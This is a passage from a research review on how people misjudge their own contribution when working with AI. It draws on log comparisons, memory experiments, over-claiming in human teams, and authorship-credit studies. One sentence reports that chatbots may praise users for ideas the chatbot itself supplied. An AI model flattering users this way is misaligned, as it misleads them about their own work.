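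One explanation is that people overlook the wording they pick up from a finished answer. Another is that the measures can't detect what people did with the outline. Someone who takes Jimmy through all five stages in order has followed the suggestion completely, but their text may share hardly any words with it. Then the person's report is right and the low similarity score is misleading. The second explanation seems more likely for the rewrite, but the first could still be true of the analysis.

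Nine people had the full answer for the analysis but did not report using it. If their texts were closer to the suggestion than unassisted texts were, the suggestion probably influenced them without their noticing or admitting it. Welzel and Vincent don't report this comparison, and they acknowledge that the experiment did not directly measure any gap between reported and actual use. They argue that people showed several kinds of influence while often describing their use as limited to ideas or direction. But people tend to answer an open question with whatever seems most important, so someone who mentions direction has not denied borrowing a phrase.

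### People who say they didn't use the AI

*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), an experiment on reading poetry, compares people who said they hadn't used the AI with people who had no access to it. It compares the quality of their answers, not how similar those answers were to the AI's. About 400 people each interpreted three poems. One group worked alone, a second saw one ready-made AI interpretation of each poem, and a third could look at up to three. After each poem, people in the AI groups said whether they had used the AI. Two graders trained in English literature scored the answers from 1 to 5.

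In the group given one AI interpretation, people denied using it for roughly half of the answers. Those answers averaged 2.19 for quality of interpretation, compared with 1.65 for people who worked alone and 2.92 for answers where people said they had used the AI. The researchers suggest that the AI's interpretation gave people a sense of what a good answer looks like, even if they chose to write their own.

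But people chose whether to use the AI, so those who declined may already have been better or keener readers. Having taken humanities courses made little difference to the quality of people's interpretations, which weakens this objection somewhat, although coursework is a poor guide to how much someone enjoys poetry.

It is also unclear what people meant by "use". Someone could read the AI's interpretation, notice how specific it was, and write an equally specific answer about a different line. They could honestly say they hadn't used the AI, even though their answer would have been worse without it. They may be mistaken to discount that influence, but a count of borrowed words would miss it too.

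To measure overlap, the researchers matched each sentence in an answer to the AI sentence that shared the most words with it, then divided the total number of shared words by the length of the answer. They separated high from low overlap at 57.1 per cent, the median for the two AI groups. That median doesn't mean that the AI typically supplied more than half of an answer, because any two interpretations of a poem will share phrases such as "the poet uses", and there is no figure for people who worked alone to show how much overlap is normal.

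### Reports of drafting and editing

Some people may know what the AI did and prefer not to say. This is a particular worry with students, because having an AI write part of an assignment can count as cheating.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is a randomized trial that gave some students access to AI for a learning task. What students reported can be compared with their ChatGPT logs, and the two matched fairly well on whether students had used AI at all. The most common use in both was having concepts explained, which 46 per cent of the students with access reported.

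Students reported using AI for writing less often than the logs showed. Seventeen per cent reported using it to draft text and 14 per cent to edit. These uses are the most likely to put the AI's words into a student's work, so leaving them out makes the student's own share look larger.

The students may have forgotten these uses, or may not have thought of fixing a sentence as editing. The researchers used a language model to sort the logged conversations by purpose, and it may have distinguished explaining from drafting differently than the students did. Students may also have concealed some uses. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that surveys can understate AI use because people want to appear competent or avoid disapproval. Comparing reports with logs can't distinguish students who misjudged their share from those who knowingly misreported it.

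### Handing personal decisions to a chatbot

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared people's reports with logs that together covered nearly four years. They studied how often people hand over personal judgments to a chatbot, which is different from the share of a piece of work that each contributed. If Dan asks a chatbot whether to leave his job, there is no finished product to divide between them, whether or not he follows the answer.

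They defined eight roles for the AI, in four pairs. In one role of each pair, the person hands a judgment to the AI, which they call using it as an oracle. In the other, the person keeps the judgment. For example, someone who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" treats the AI as a decision-maker, while someone who asks for ways to identify them treats it as a strategist. The pair closest to assisted writing is ghost-writer and editor. A ghost-writer works out what to say and writes it, while an editor revises a draft that already contains the substance.

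The 52 participants were regular users of ChatGPT or Claude in the United States. They first said which of the eight roles they had used and ranked those by frequency. They then ran their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages, through a tool that used a language model to assign each message to one of the roles or to none. They shared the labels with the researchers.

Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent role. If everyone had picked one of the eight roles at random, about six or seven would have been right.

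People also tended to underreport oracle roles, in which the AI makes the judgment. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent roles in the log, the person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for roles that leave the judgment with the person. Across the whole group, decision-maker ranked first in the logs but fourth in the self-reports. Deliberator, a role in which the AI sets out the considerations without giving a verdict, ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs.

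People reported a smaller proportion of oracle messages than their full history contained. They might have been thinking only of the past few months when they answered, but that should have led to the opposite mistake, because the proportion rose over the years.

The labels are a more serious concern. Two experts labelled a sample of the messages, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. So the boundary between asking for a decision and asking for help with one is partly a matter of opinion, and someone who types "make a plan for my evening" may not feel that they have handed over a decision.

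To avoid making people defensive, Cheng and colleagues never mentioned possible harms and described the two kinds of use in plain words, as "tell me what to think or do" and "help me work it out myself". The second description is still more flattering, and some people may have chosen it for that reason. A wrong ranking can also be a small mistake, since people can easily swap two roles that each make up about a fifth of their messages.

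The same kind of mistake could affect how people estimate their share of the work. If people tend to remember asking for options when they asked for an answer, Tess may remember discussing several theses with the AI when she asked it for one. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and an essay someone has just finished may be easier to remember than years of messages.

### Creative professionals who say they are in charge

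In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues set out to show that most creative professionals underestimate AI's contribution to their work. They had noticed that some people described giving a great deal of work to AI and then insisted "I am fully in charge". They analysed interviews with 125 designers, writers, musicians, photographers and others, dropping five people who did no creative work or had very unusual professions. The AI company Anthropic had conducted the interviews with an AI interviewer and published them.

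The first method counts short subject-verb-object phrases, treating "I make decisions" as human agency and "I use AI" as AI agency. The AI's share of a passage is the number of AI phrases divided by the total of both kinds. This share was high where people explained how AI fitted into their process, and much lower where they said who was directing the creative decisions. A second method, which uses a language model to compare phrases by meaning, gave a broadly similar pattern.

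The interviewer's questions could produce this pattern even if people aren't deceiving themselves. People will talk about using AI when asked how it fits into their work, and about decisions when asked who drives them. Counting "I use AI" as the AI's action makes the contrast stronger, because it treats every description of using the tool as evidence that the tool was in control.

To get a more independent judgment, Vintar and colleagues asked nine professionals from similar fields to read the interviews without the part about who was directing the work. On average, these raters scored the AI's contribution at 32 out of 100 for ideas and 24 for authorship. A quarter of the interviews got 40 or more for authorship.

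On average, the raters also thought that most of the work was human, which does little to refute people who say they make the decisions. The ratings varied too much for the average to settle every individual case, and the raters were in a poor position to judge. They saw neither the work nor any log of it, so the AI's "actual" role is a rater's interpretation of what an interviewee described. A rater could not have known if the interviewee left out something the AI did.

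The raters also applied different standards. The design rater always gave the AI zero for authorship, because the law does not recognise an AI as an author. Only one rater judged each field, so it is impossible to distinguish differences between fields from differences between raters.

Vintar and colleagues illustrate the discrepancy with a freelance photographer who edited a picture of a dress. The client wanted red tape along the back slit and an embroidered heart. The photographer generated both with Photoshop's AI and finished in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The rater gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship, while the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions "most of the time".

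The photographer may not be mistaken. The AI did much of the execution, but the photographer says the tape and the heart were the client's ideas, so a score of 90 for the AI's ideas is harder to defend than anything the photographer said. Dan's essay also illustrates that being in charge of the work is not the same as doing a share of it.

Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results "weakly support" the hypothesis. Even that seems too strong for underestimated shares, because they had neither interviewees' estimates of a share nor a measured share to compare them with.

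### People who give the AI most of the credit

Min Tang of the University Institute of Schaffhausen and four colleagues found people who played down their own control. In their experiment, published in *The Journal of Creative Behavior*, 202 students in Germany did creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. Some worked in pairs, and others used Google or ChatGPT.

*Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that students who worked in pairs thought both partners had contributed equally. Those who used Google saw themselves as the main source of the ideas, while those who used ChatGPT thought the AI had done most of the creative work. This is evidence that people don't always claim too large a share for themselves, though members of human teams often do.

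The study doesn't show that the students gave ChatGPT too much credit. As Dolan notes, the researchers did not analyse the students' exchanges with ChatGPT, so we don't know who proposed which ideas. ChatGPT can list twenty uses for a fork in seconds, and students who copied such a list would have been right to credit it. Answers produced with ChatGPT tended to be longer, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it.

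The task may also explain the difference between these students and the professionals. The researchers had already decided what the students should produce, so the students had little left to do in shaping the goal. Someone who only needs a list of ideas, and gets it from an AI, can claim less of the work than a designer who chose the project, dealt with the client and rejected several drafts.

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint that people's sense of authorship can follow how similar their text is to the chatbot's. The researchers randomly assigned 24 students to write an essay without a chatbot, with at most three prompts, or with unlimited prompts. The unlimited group's essays were more similar to the chatbot's replies than the limited group's (0.552 against 0.444, where 1 is the closest match). Only two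 of the eight students in the unlimited group would have submitted the essay as their own work, and the other six were unsure. In the limited group, five of eight would have submitted it.

With eight students in each group, the difference in similarity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The limited chatbot also gave shorter and more general replies, so the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. A student's willingness to submit an essay depends on what she thinks the rules allow as well as on how much of it she thinks is hers.

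### Do the errors go in one direction?

These studies measured different things, so their results can't be averaged into a typical error. In the table, "Direction of error" means the direction the evidence suggests, even if the study couldn't establish it.

| Study | Task | What the researchers compared with people's reports | Direction of error | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welzel and Vincent | Analysing a story and rewriting a scene | Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Unclear | 47 people |
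| *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* | Interpreting poems | Quality of answers, against people without AI | AI's influence possibly understated | About 400 people |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Learning task | Purposes of use in ChatGPT logs | AI's drafting and editing understated | Students with AI access in a randomized trial |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal questions to chatbots | Roles of the AI in chat histories | Handing over of judgments understated | 52 people |
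| Vintar and colleagues | Creative work | Phrases and outside ratings from the same interviews | AI's part possibly understated | 120 interviews |
| Tang's experiment, from Dolan | Generating ideas | Nothing | Unknown; people credited the AI with most of the work | 202 students, including those without AI |
| Christenson and colleagues | Short essay | Similarity to the chatbot's replies | Unknown; less ownership with higher similarity | 24 students, 16 with AI |

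Both comparisons with logs of AI use suggest that people understate what the AI did. They are the table's best evidence of misjudgment, but neither measures a contribution share, and in both, embarrassment could explain some of the gap between people's reports and the logs. Tang's students show that people don't always play down the AI's part, though the students may simply have judged it correctly.

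None of these studies compares a person's percentage estimate with a percentage measured from the record, so they don't show whether people generally overestimate or underestimate their own share. They better support a narrower conclusion, that people usually know whether they used an AI but are less reliable about what they used it for.

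## Why do people misjudge who did what?

People who know they used an AI may still misjudge what it did because they have forgotten. *The AI Memory Gap* tested this with 184 adults in the United States and Britain, who did some parts of a task alone and other parts with a chatbot. About a week later, they tried to remember which parts they had done with the chatbot.

### Forgetting who had the idea

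In the first session, each person entered five ideas, in one to three keywords each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. They thought of the ideas for four problems themselves and copied the ideas for the other four from a chatbot that used GPT-4.1-mini. They then turned each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, writing half of the sentences themselves and copying half from the chatbot. As a result, some sentences combined the AI's idea with the person's wording, and others the reverse. The software blocked pasting when people worked alone and allowed only pasting and deleting when they used the chatbot, so the researchers knew where each piece of text came from.

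In the second session, people saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, all without the original keywords. They said which sentences they remembered working on and, for each of those, whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the answers.

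| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People most often misjudged whose idea it was when the AI had come up with the idea and they had written it up. They claimed 62 per cent of these ideas as their own, a higher error rate than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Tess, who wrote up the AI's thesis, is in a similar position.

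People seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence expressing it. When they had written the sentence themselves, they credited the AI with 8 per cent of their own ideas and 38 per cent of the AI's. When the AI had written it, they credited the AI with 36 per cent of their own ideas and 79 per cent of the AI's. Who wrote the sentence therefore affected their answers about as much as whose idea it was.

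The researchers conclude that people remember sources better if they use AI for both steps or for neither. But the same pattern could appear without any better memory, because anyone who assumes that the same party did both steps will be right in those cases.

People also could barely tell when they were wrong. When they had come up with the idea and written it up themselves, they identified its source with 92 per cent accuracy, and their average confidence was 85 out of 100. When they had written up the AI's idea, their accuracy fell to 38 per cent but their confidence fell only to 80, and they were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

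Many of these mistakes cancel out in a person's overall share, so someone can be wrong about many items and still give an accurate total. The AI supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. On average across the four rows, people credited it with about 40 per cent of the ideas and almost exactly 50 per cent of the sentences.

### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who remembers nothing will still get about half of the answers right by guessing. To allow for this, the researchers used a multinomial processing tree, which describes each answer as the result of a few steps with unknown probabilities. A person who recognises a sentence either remembers the source, with probability s, or guesses. If they guess, they answer "AI" with probability β. The chance of a right answer is then:

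- for the AI's ideas: s + (1 − s)β
- for the person's own ideas: s + (1 − s)(1 − β)

These two chances add up to 1 + s. Guessing alone can't raise the sum above 1, whichever answer people favor, so any excess over 1 must come from memory.

The researchers estimated that people remembered the source of about two in five ideas (s = 0.39) and three in five sentences (s = 0.62). When people had forgotten the source, they were more likely to guess that an idea was their own (β = 0.43) and that a sentence was the AI's (β = 0.60). The researchers suggest that an idea with no details attached feels like one's own thought, while people associate fluent sentences with a chatbot.

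The estimates of s may be too high as measures of memory, because 58 per cent of people said they used clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling. The model also uses one value of s for all four rows of the table, which implies that people would be right about 65 per cent of the AI's ideas regardless of who wrote the sentence. The real figures were 38 and 79 per cent, so the model can't show how much of the worst result came from forgetting and how much from a bad guess.

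No one took the memory test straight after the first session, so some of the mistakes could have been there from the start. Probably not many were, because people had to copy the AI's text themselves and could hardly have missed where it came from, so the experiment is good evidence about forgetting. However, it tested what people remember without help, and real users can often reopen the chat.

### Remembering one's own work best

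People also misjudge their share when no AI is involved. In 1979, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much of the responsibility each of them had for household activities such as making breakfast and shopping. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports that the two spouses' answers added up to 103 per cent on average. Psychologists call this over-claiming. The spouses also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and messing up the house, so wanting to look good probably doesn't fully explain it. Ross and Sicoly argued that people notice and remember their own work more easily than a partner's because they are always present for it.

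Some joint results, like Lewontin's wall, can't be divided into shares, so a total above 100 per cent doesn't always mean that someone has the facts wrong. The best tests of over-claiming therefore use tasks in which the result is the sum of the separate contributions.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that people would over-claim more in larger groups, where there are more contributions to overlook. In one experiment, 339 visitors to a Chicago museum joined random teams of three or six and squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as they could in a minute. Members' claimed shares added up to 104 per cent in teams of three and 114 per cent in teams of six. The total was highest, at 123 per cent, in teams of six whose members had estimated only their own share. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, since few people take much pride in squeezing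 a handgrip.

### Claiming half of a riddle

*(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment in which 291 people, in online teams of three, discussed a riddle by chat for three to eight minutes. Each person then divided 100 per cent of the credit among the three members. Outside raters read the chat and did the same. Team members earned up to a dollar for accuracy, measured by how close they came to the raters' average.

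Fifty-three per cent of participants claimed more than half of the credit, but the raters gave that much to only 25 per cent. On average, participants claimed 51 per cent of the credit and the raters gave them 33 per cent.

Forgetting can't explain much of this gap, because the transcript was on the screen while people made their claims. The gap was about the same size in another group, who made their claims three days later. These results suggest that a plain chat log may not correct people's estimates.

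The raters could have been wrong instead. Someone who worked out most of the riddle silently and typed only the answer knows about effort that a rater can't see. But this doesn't explain how three people can each deserve 51 per cent, since their shares would add up to 153 per cent.

A second task measured contributions without relying on raters. Teams of three students took turns adding up small numbers, and each student's share was the percentage of the team's correct answers they gave. In the group that answered three days later, students claimed 44 per cent of the contribution on average, although the true average for a team of three is about 33. They also guessed that they had given 40 per cent of the correct answers. So about 7 of the 11 excess points came from overestimating their share of correct answers. The other 4 could reflect a different view of what counts as a contribution,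 since students could also help their team by voting to skip a slow teammate.

### Is memory really the reason?

People may over-claim without first recalling a list of their own good deeds. *On the Testability of the Availability Heuristic* describes an experiment that timed people's responses. The results suggest that mostly recalling examples of their own work is not why people claim more than their partner.

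Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that listing more of their own contributions can lower the share of the work people claim. They asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to list either three or ten things they had contributed to a group project and then estimate their share. To compare groups of different sizes, they multiplied each estimate by the number of members, so accurate estimates would average 100 per cent. The average was 164 per cent for people who listed three contributions and 135 per cent for people who listed ten. Ten contributions were harder to think of, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they had done less.

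People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Asked what percentage of the work they did, they may instead judge whether they did a lot, which doesn't require comparing themselves with anyone else. In an online study that Schroeder describes, 1,962 people recalled a group they had worked in. When nobody reminded them of the other members, the percentage they gave depended mostly on how much work they thought they had done in absolute terms.

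Unlike simple vanity, this explanation predicts that people will overestimate their share when everyone in the group, including them, did a lot, and underestimate it when everyone did little. *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* (Kruger and Savitsky, 2009) reports this pattern. People overestimated their share of tasks to which the group had contributed a lot and underestimated their share of tasks to which it had contributed little, even though both kinds of task reflected well on whoever did them.

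### Thinking about partners one at a time

If people overlook their partners' work, asking them to think about that work should lower the share they claim for themselves. Savitsky and colleagues tested this in 2005. Schroeder reports that in one of their experiments, Harvard students remembered a team of three to six people, and some students drew a picture of each teammate. Claims for one of the team's tasks came to 143 per cent among students who didn't draw their teammates and nearly 107 per cent among those who did.

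Caruso and colleagues tried a more practical version with 197 authors of journal articles that had three to six authors. One group estimated only their own percentage of the work. The other group wrote down their co-authors' initials, considered what each person had contributed, and gave everyone a percentage. Adjusted for the number of authors, claims averaged 140 per cent in the first group and 123 per cent in the second. First and second authors were the most likely to reply, and they usually do more of the work, so the 140 per cent average isn't proof that the first group claimed too much. But the researchers had assigned the articles to the two groups at random, so the mix of authors who replied is less likely to explain the 17-point difference.

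People claim less of the work when they are also asked about the others involved. Those who give everyone a percentage may cut their own share to make the total 100, but an experiment with MBA study groups suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Students who only listed the other members' names also claimed less than students who rated only themselves. In the study of 1,962 people, claims fell even when people estimated their own share before everyone else's.

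These experiments are the closest human precedent for showing someone a breakdown of their work with an AI. Unlike a breakdown, though, a drawing of a teammate contains no new information about who did what. It changed people's estimates only by changing what they were thinking about. So if users lower their estimate of their own share after reading an analysis of their chat, they may have learned something from it, or they may just have started thinking about the AI's part. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a comparison group that lists the AI's contributions from memory and sees no analysis.

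A lower claim is also not always more accurate, because a person who did most of the work may lower their estimate as readily as someone who didn't.

Thinking about others also had a drawback. Among authors who had considered their co-authors, those who claimed more of the work were less interested in a new project with the same people (a correlation of −0.40). Among authors who had considered only themselves, the two were almost unrelated (−0.09). Caruso and colleagues argue that looking closely at others' work draws attention to how little some of them did.

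### Decisions inside a finished draft

Suppose Dan asks an AI to plan three days in Rome with his parents and lists the sights they want to see. The draft has two sights each morning, a café stop at eleven and free afternoons. Dan swaps one museum for another and books the tickets. He never specified the pace or the rest stops, and he may never have thought of them as decisions. If someone later asks who planned the trip, he can truthfully say he chose the sights, but he has no memory of the other choices.

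If the AI had asked how much walking his parents could manage, Dan would have known that the pace was a choice. A finished itinerary shows only the chosen pace, not the alternatives. He is most likely to notice a choice when he dislikes it, so he may overlook the AI's good guesses.

Schroeder describes a similar pattern among people in experiments on word-search puzzles. Some team members circled words while a "manager" coordinated them. The workers thought the managers had contributed less than the managers believed. When workers saw a video of managers planning the strategy before the game, they gave the managers more credit, though still less than the managers claimed.

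The managers may not have deserved this extra credit. In three of the experiments, teams with managers found about as many words as teams with someone who only watched. A video shows that a person was busy planning but not whether the plan helped. Similarly, a breakdown of an AI conversation could list many decisions by the AI and make its part look important, even if Dan would have chosen much the same pace himself.

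There is little direct evidence on how unnoticed AI decisions affect people's estimates of their share of the work. Kim and colleagues traced many of users' own requirements to something the AI had supplied, and some participants in their user study were surprised by decisions they hadn't noticed. Neither finding measures the effect on those estimates. *The AI Memory Gap* doesn't measure it either, because people in that experiment chose each idea they copied. The paper predicts worse memory when the AI makes decisions on its own, but doesn't test this.

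A fairly simple experiment could separate forgetting from other causes of misjudgment. Researchers could give people a finished itinerary, let them edit it, and ask immediately afterwards who had decided the pace, the rest stops and the order of the sights. Mistakes made that soon could hardly be due to forgetting.

### From human teams to AI

Of the possible explanations, only forgetting has been tested directly with AI in a large study. The evidence that people overlook a partner's work comes from human teams, and there are reasons to think the effect could be either weaker or stronger with a chatbot.

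A user and a chatbot form a group of two, and people over-claim only a little in groups that small. The married couples' estimates of their own shares added up to only 103 per cent. Caruso and colleagues left out articles with two authors because they expected little over-claiming when there is only one other person to consider. A user also sees the chatbot's replies on screen, whereas a husband may be out of the house when his wife does the shopping. Users see less of the AI's work when an agent works on its own for an hour and returns a finished product.

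On the other hand, a chatbot doesn't normally dispute a user's claims, as a teammate might. In the riddle teams, the gap between claims and ratings fell from 18 to about 12.5 points when members could discuss their contributions and knew that their teammates would see the claims. In the adding task, 43 per cent of students claimed too high a rank in their team when teammates would see the claims but couldn't discuss them, compared with 24 per cent when teammates could discuss them. If a chatbot also praises users for ideas it supplied, as *Dead Cognitions* describes, that could inflate their claims further.

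The amount of text an AI produces could have the opposite effect. People who judge their share by how much work they did may claim very little when a chatbot writes 1,500 words in a few seconds. Tang's students thought ChatGPT had done most of the work, which would fit this explanation, but they may have been right.

Researchers can't test any of this by adding up claims, as they do with human teams, because the AI has no independent view of its share to set beside Dan's estimate. They have to measure the share and compare his estimate with that. The direction of the error may differ between ideas and text. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people gave the AI too little credit for ideas but were about right on average for sentences. Each text was only one sentence long, however, so researchers can't tell from this experiment what happens when the AI writes several pages.

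## How do people turn a contribution into credit?

Suppose Tess and her teacher read the transcript and agree that the AI proposed the thesis and Tess wrote every sentence. Tess says she is the sole author, while the teacher thinks the AI deserves a mention. They are applying different standards of credit, and may also disagree about whether software can deserve credit at all.

This kind of disagreement is hard to study in real projects, because people who divide the credit differently may also remember the events differently. He et al. avoided this problem by describing the events to participants. They asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a text at work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for 77 people and a human colleague for the other 78, assigned at random.

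Everyone then decided how much credit the partner should get for each of 18 contributions. Nine differed in type, from correcting spelling to adding new ideas, and five differed in amount, from nothing to the whole text. The other four differed in initiative, for example whether the partner wrote a complete text unprompted or on request.

People answered on a seven-step scale, which He and colleagues converted to scores from −3 (the person is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author). At −2 the partner is acknowledged, at −1 the partner is the secondary author, and at 0 the two are equal authors. The table shows some of the average scores.

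| What the partner did | AI | Colleague | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Turned the person's notes and ideas into a text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote about half | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Wrote everything | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Wrote a complete text unprompted | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

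He and colleagues used the case in which the partner wrote nothing as an attention check, which leaves 17 comparisons. The AI got less credit than the colleague in 15 of them, and the difference was significant in 11. Those 11 gaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 of a step, so people still gave the AI credit, but somewhat less than they gave the colleague.

The wording of a contribution can matter more to credit than who made it. Two true descriptions of how Dan's essay was written lead to credit that differs by two steps. Saying that Dan asked an AI to write his whole essay gives the AI a score of 2.05 and leaves Dan with only an acknowledgement. Saying that the AI turned Dan's ideas into a text gives it a score of −0.04 and makes the two equal authors.

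The averages may also hide a split between people who refuse on principle to give an AI more than an acknowledgement and people who treat it exactly like a colleague. If one person in seven were in the first group and everyone else in the second, the average for writing everything would fall from 2.70 to 2.03, almost exactly the AI's actual average. Answers about that case did vary more for the AI than for the colleague. One respondent wrote that an AI whose work needs human review is simply a tool and can't be an equal author.

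### Is it a mistake to give an AI less credit?

He et al. call the gap a bias. That seems right if the purpose of credit is to tell readers where each part of a text came from, because the same idea should get the same credit whoever supplied it. On this scale, any credit the AI loses also goes to the person, who may have done nothing more to earn it. But that shift is partly a flaw in the scale, which had no option for a text without an author. Someone who asked an AI to write everything, and who thinks software can't be an author, had to name the AI, name themselves or answer "unsure".

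The respondents also thought credit had other purposes. One said it determines who gets paid, and another wanted a human whom readers could contact. Some cared about effort, which may be why people rated the amount of writing as less important for an AI than for a colleague (3.87 against 4.24 out of 5). If credit is meant to reward effort or identify someone who will answer questions, it is reasonable to give an AI less credit for identical work.

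However, the average respondent did not treat the AI as a mere tool, and gave it at least an acknowledgement for everything except correcting spelling and grammar. The gap also disappeared when the partner wrote a complete text unprompted. Perhaps people thought that asking an AI for a text takes more skill than asking a colleague. One respondent said this, citing the work of writing prompts and choosing models. If others made the same assumption, they weren't comparing identical contributions, and some of the gap reflects a belief about how much the person contributed.

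Whether an AI seems like a tool can also depend on how someone describes it. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait it advertised as the creation of an artificial intelligence, for $432,500. The art collective Obvious received all the money, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose code the collective had apparently reused with few changes.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such descriptions with a story modelled on this case. Some people read about an artist who used an AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist. The second group held the AI more responsible for the result and the human artist less responsible. They also gave the human artist a smaller share of the money or the fine, and the technologist who had developed the AI a larger share. They may have inferred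 that a human working with an "AI artist" had done less, but the result suggests that many people don't have a firm rule about what software deserves.

### Arguing about the standard

People can still give reasons for preferring one standard to another. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether the person's own judgment and reasons shaped how the work developed, and whether they could reject the direction the AI was taking, rather than on how many steps they performed, who had the first idea or who made the final choice. By this standard, Tess can be the author of an essay whose thesis came from the AI if she tested the thesis and her own reasons shaped the argument. Her claim is much weaker if she wrote up whatever the AI suggested, even if she typed just as much.

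Some disputes arise because people use "author" for several roles. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that people should judge each claim against the role it names. Someone who selects and substantially revises an AI's passages may have a good claim to be the editor but a poor one to be the sole creator. Tess and her teacher might agree at once on the credit "written by Tess, from a thesis suggested by an AI".

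### Signing a text that someone else wrote

The study by He and colleagues used imaginary work, but an earlier experiment by Draxler and colleagues tested whom people named as the author of a text they had just produced. In July 2022, 30 people each made four postcards from New York and uploaded them to a website that looked like a blog. They wrote one themselves and used GPT-3, an early language model, for the other three. For one of these they changed up to 30 words of GPT-3's draft, for another they chose from three finished postcards, and for the remaining one they took the only postcard on offer.

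In a study by Draxler and colleagues, people uploaded text through a form with an empty author field, where they could name anyone. Separately, they used a slider from "me" to "AI" to show whom the text should belong to. The study found that people did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text, yet often didn't name the AI as an author. The researchers call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect, and they found it again in a second study with 96 people. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Training the model on a person's own writing did not change the effect.

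These people probably judged their contribution correctly, since someone who has just accepted a ready-made postcard knows who wrote it. They weren't necessarily being dishonest, because a postcard normally carries the sender's name and the form had no question about AI. Many of them favored disclosure as a general rule. According to He and colleagues, 43 per cent of people in the first study and 62 per cent in the second thought it should be mandatory.

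The second study also included texts that people believed a human ghostwriter had written. People were more willing to say that a text belonged to a human ghostwriter than to an AI, so the gap between who they said owned a text and who they declared as its author was larger for human ghostwriters. People also sign texts by human ghostwriters. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) could give the impression that only AI ghostwriters go uncredited, because it describes the effect as writers being less likely to disclose an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's.

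Later research suggests why people don't credit the AI. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* cites fear of stigma, and reports that some students rewrite the AI's text in a different style to hide where it came from. The AI's autonomy may also matter. According to *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), programmers' sense of ownership and willingness to disclose AI use both vary with it. Not crediting the AI is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes they did.

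### When people disown the work

In August 2026, Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Sixty-four people described at least one. They tended not to feel that work was theirs when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Work did feel like theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten what it produced. Some felt more ownership because working out what was wrong with a bad AI draft had shown them what they wanted.

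Ownership did not depend on being able to do the work alone. Only 42 per cent said that, without AI, they could definitely have done the task they felt they owned, compared with 63 per cent for the task they disowned. One respondent had stopped writing children's books because they couldn't illustrate them, but felt strong ownership of a book with AI illustrations. People did disown results they couldn't understand, though. One said they didn't even feel responsible for a program the AI had written.

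These answers don't prove that leading the work creates ownership. Many of the disowned tasks were routine emails or formatting that people would rather not have done at all. Not caring about a task may explain both why they approved the AI's version without much thought and why it didn't feel like theirs. The postcard experiment is better evidence that influence matters, because everyone used all four methods for the same kind of task. Wei and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and social media, and most were heavy AI users, so the percentages may not apply to other people.

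Some respondents were reluctant to mention the AI because they expected others to assume it had done everything. People with this worry would generally rather explain how they had used the AI than accept a label that said only "AI-generated". A breakdown of the conversation could help them by showing what they did themselves.

### Who answers for a bad judgment?

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a trace of contributions can't settle who is responsible. Suppose a scientist reviewing a conference paper submits an objection that an AI wrote, and the objection turns out to be wrong. The judgment has become the reviewer's own if they checked the objection against the paper and can defend it. If they can't explain it, nobody owns the judgment, even though the review has a responsible person's name attached. The trace could look the same in both cases, because the AI may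 have written the same words.

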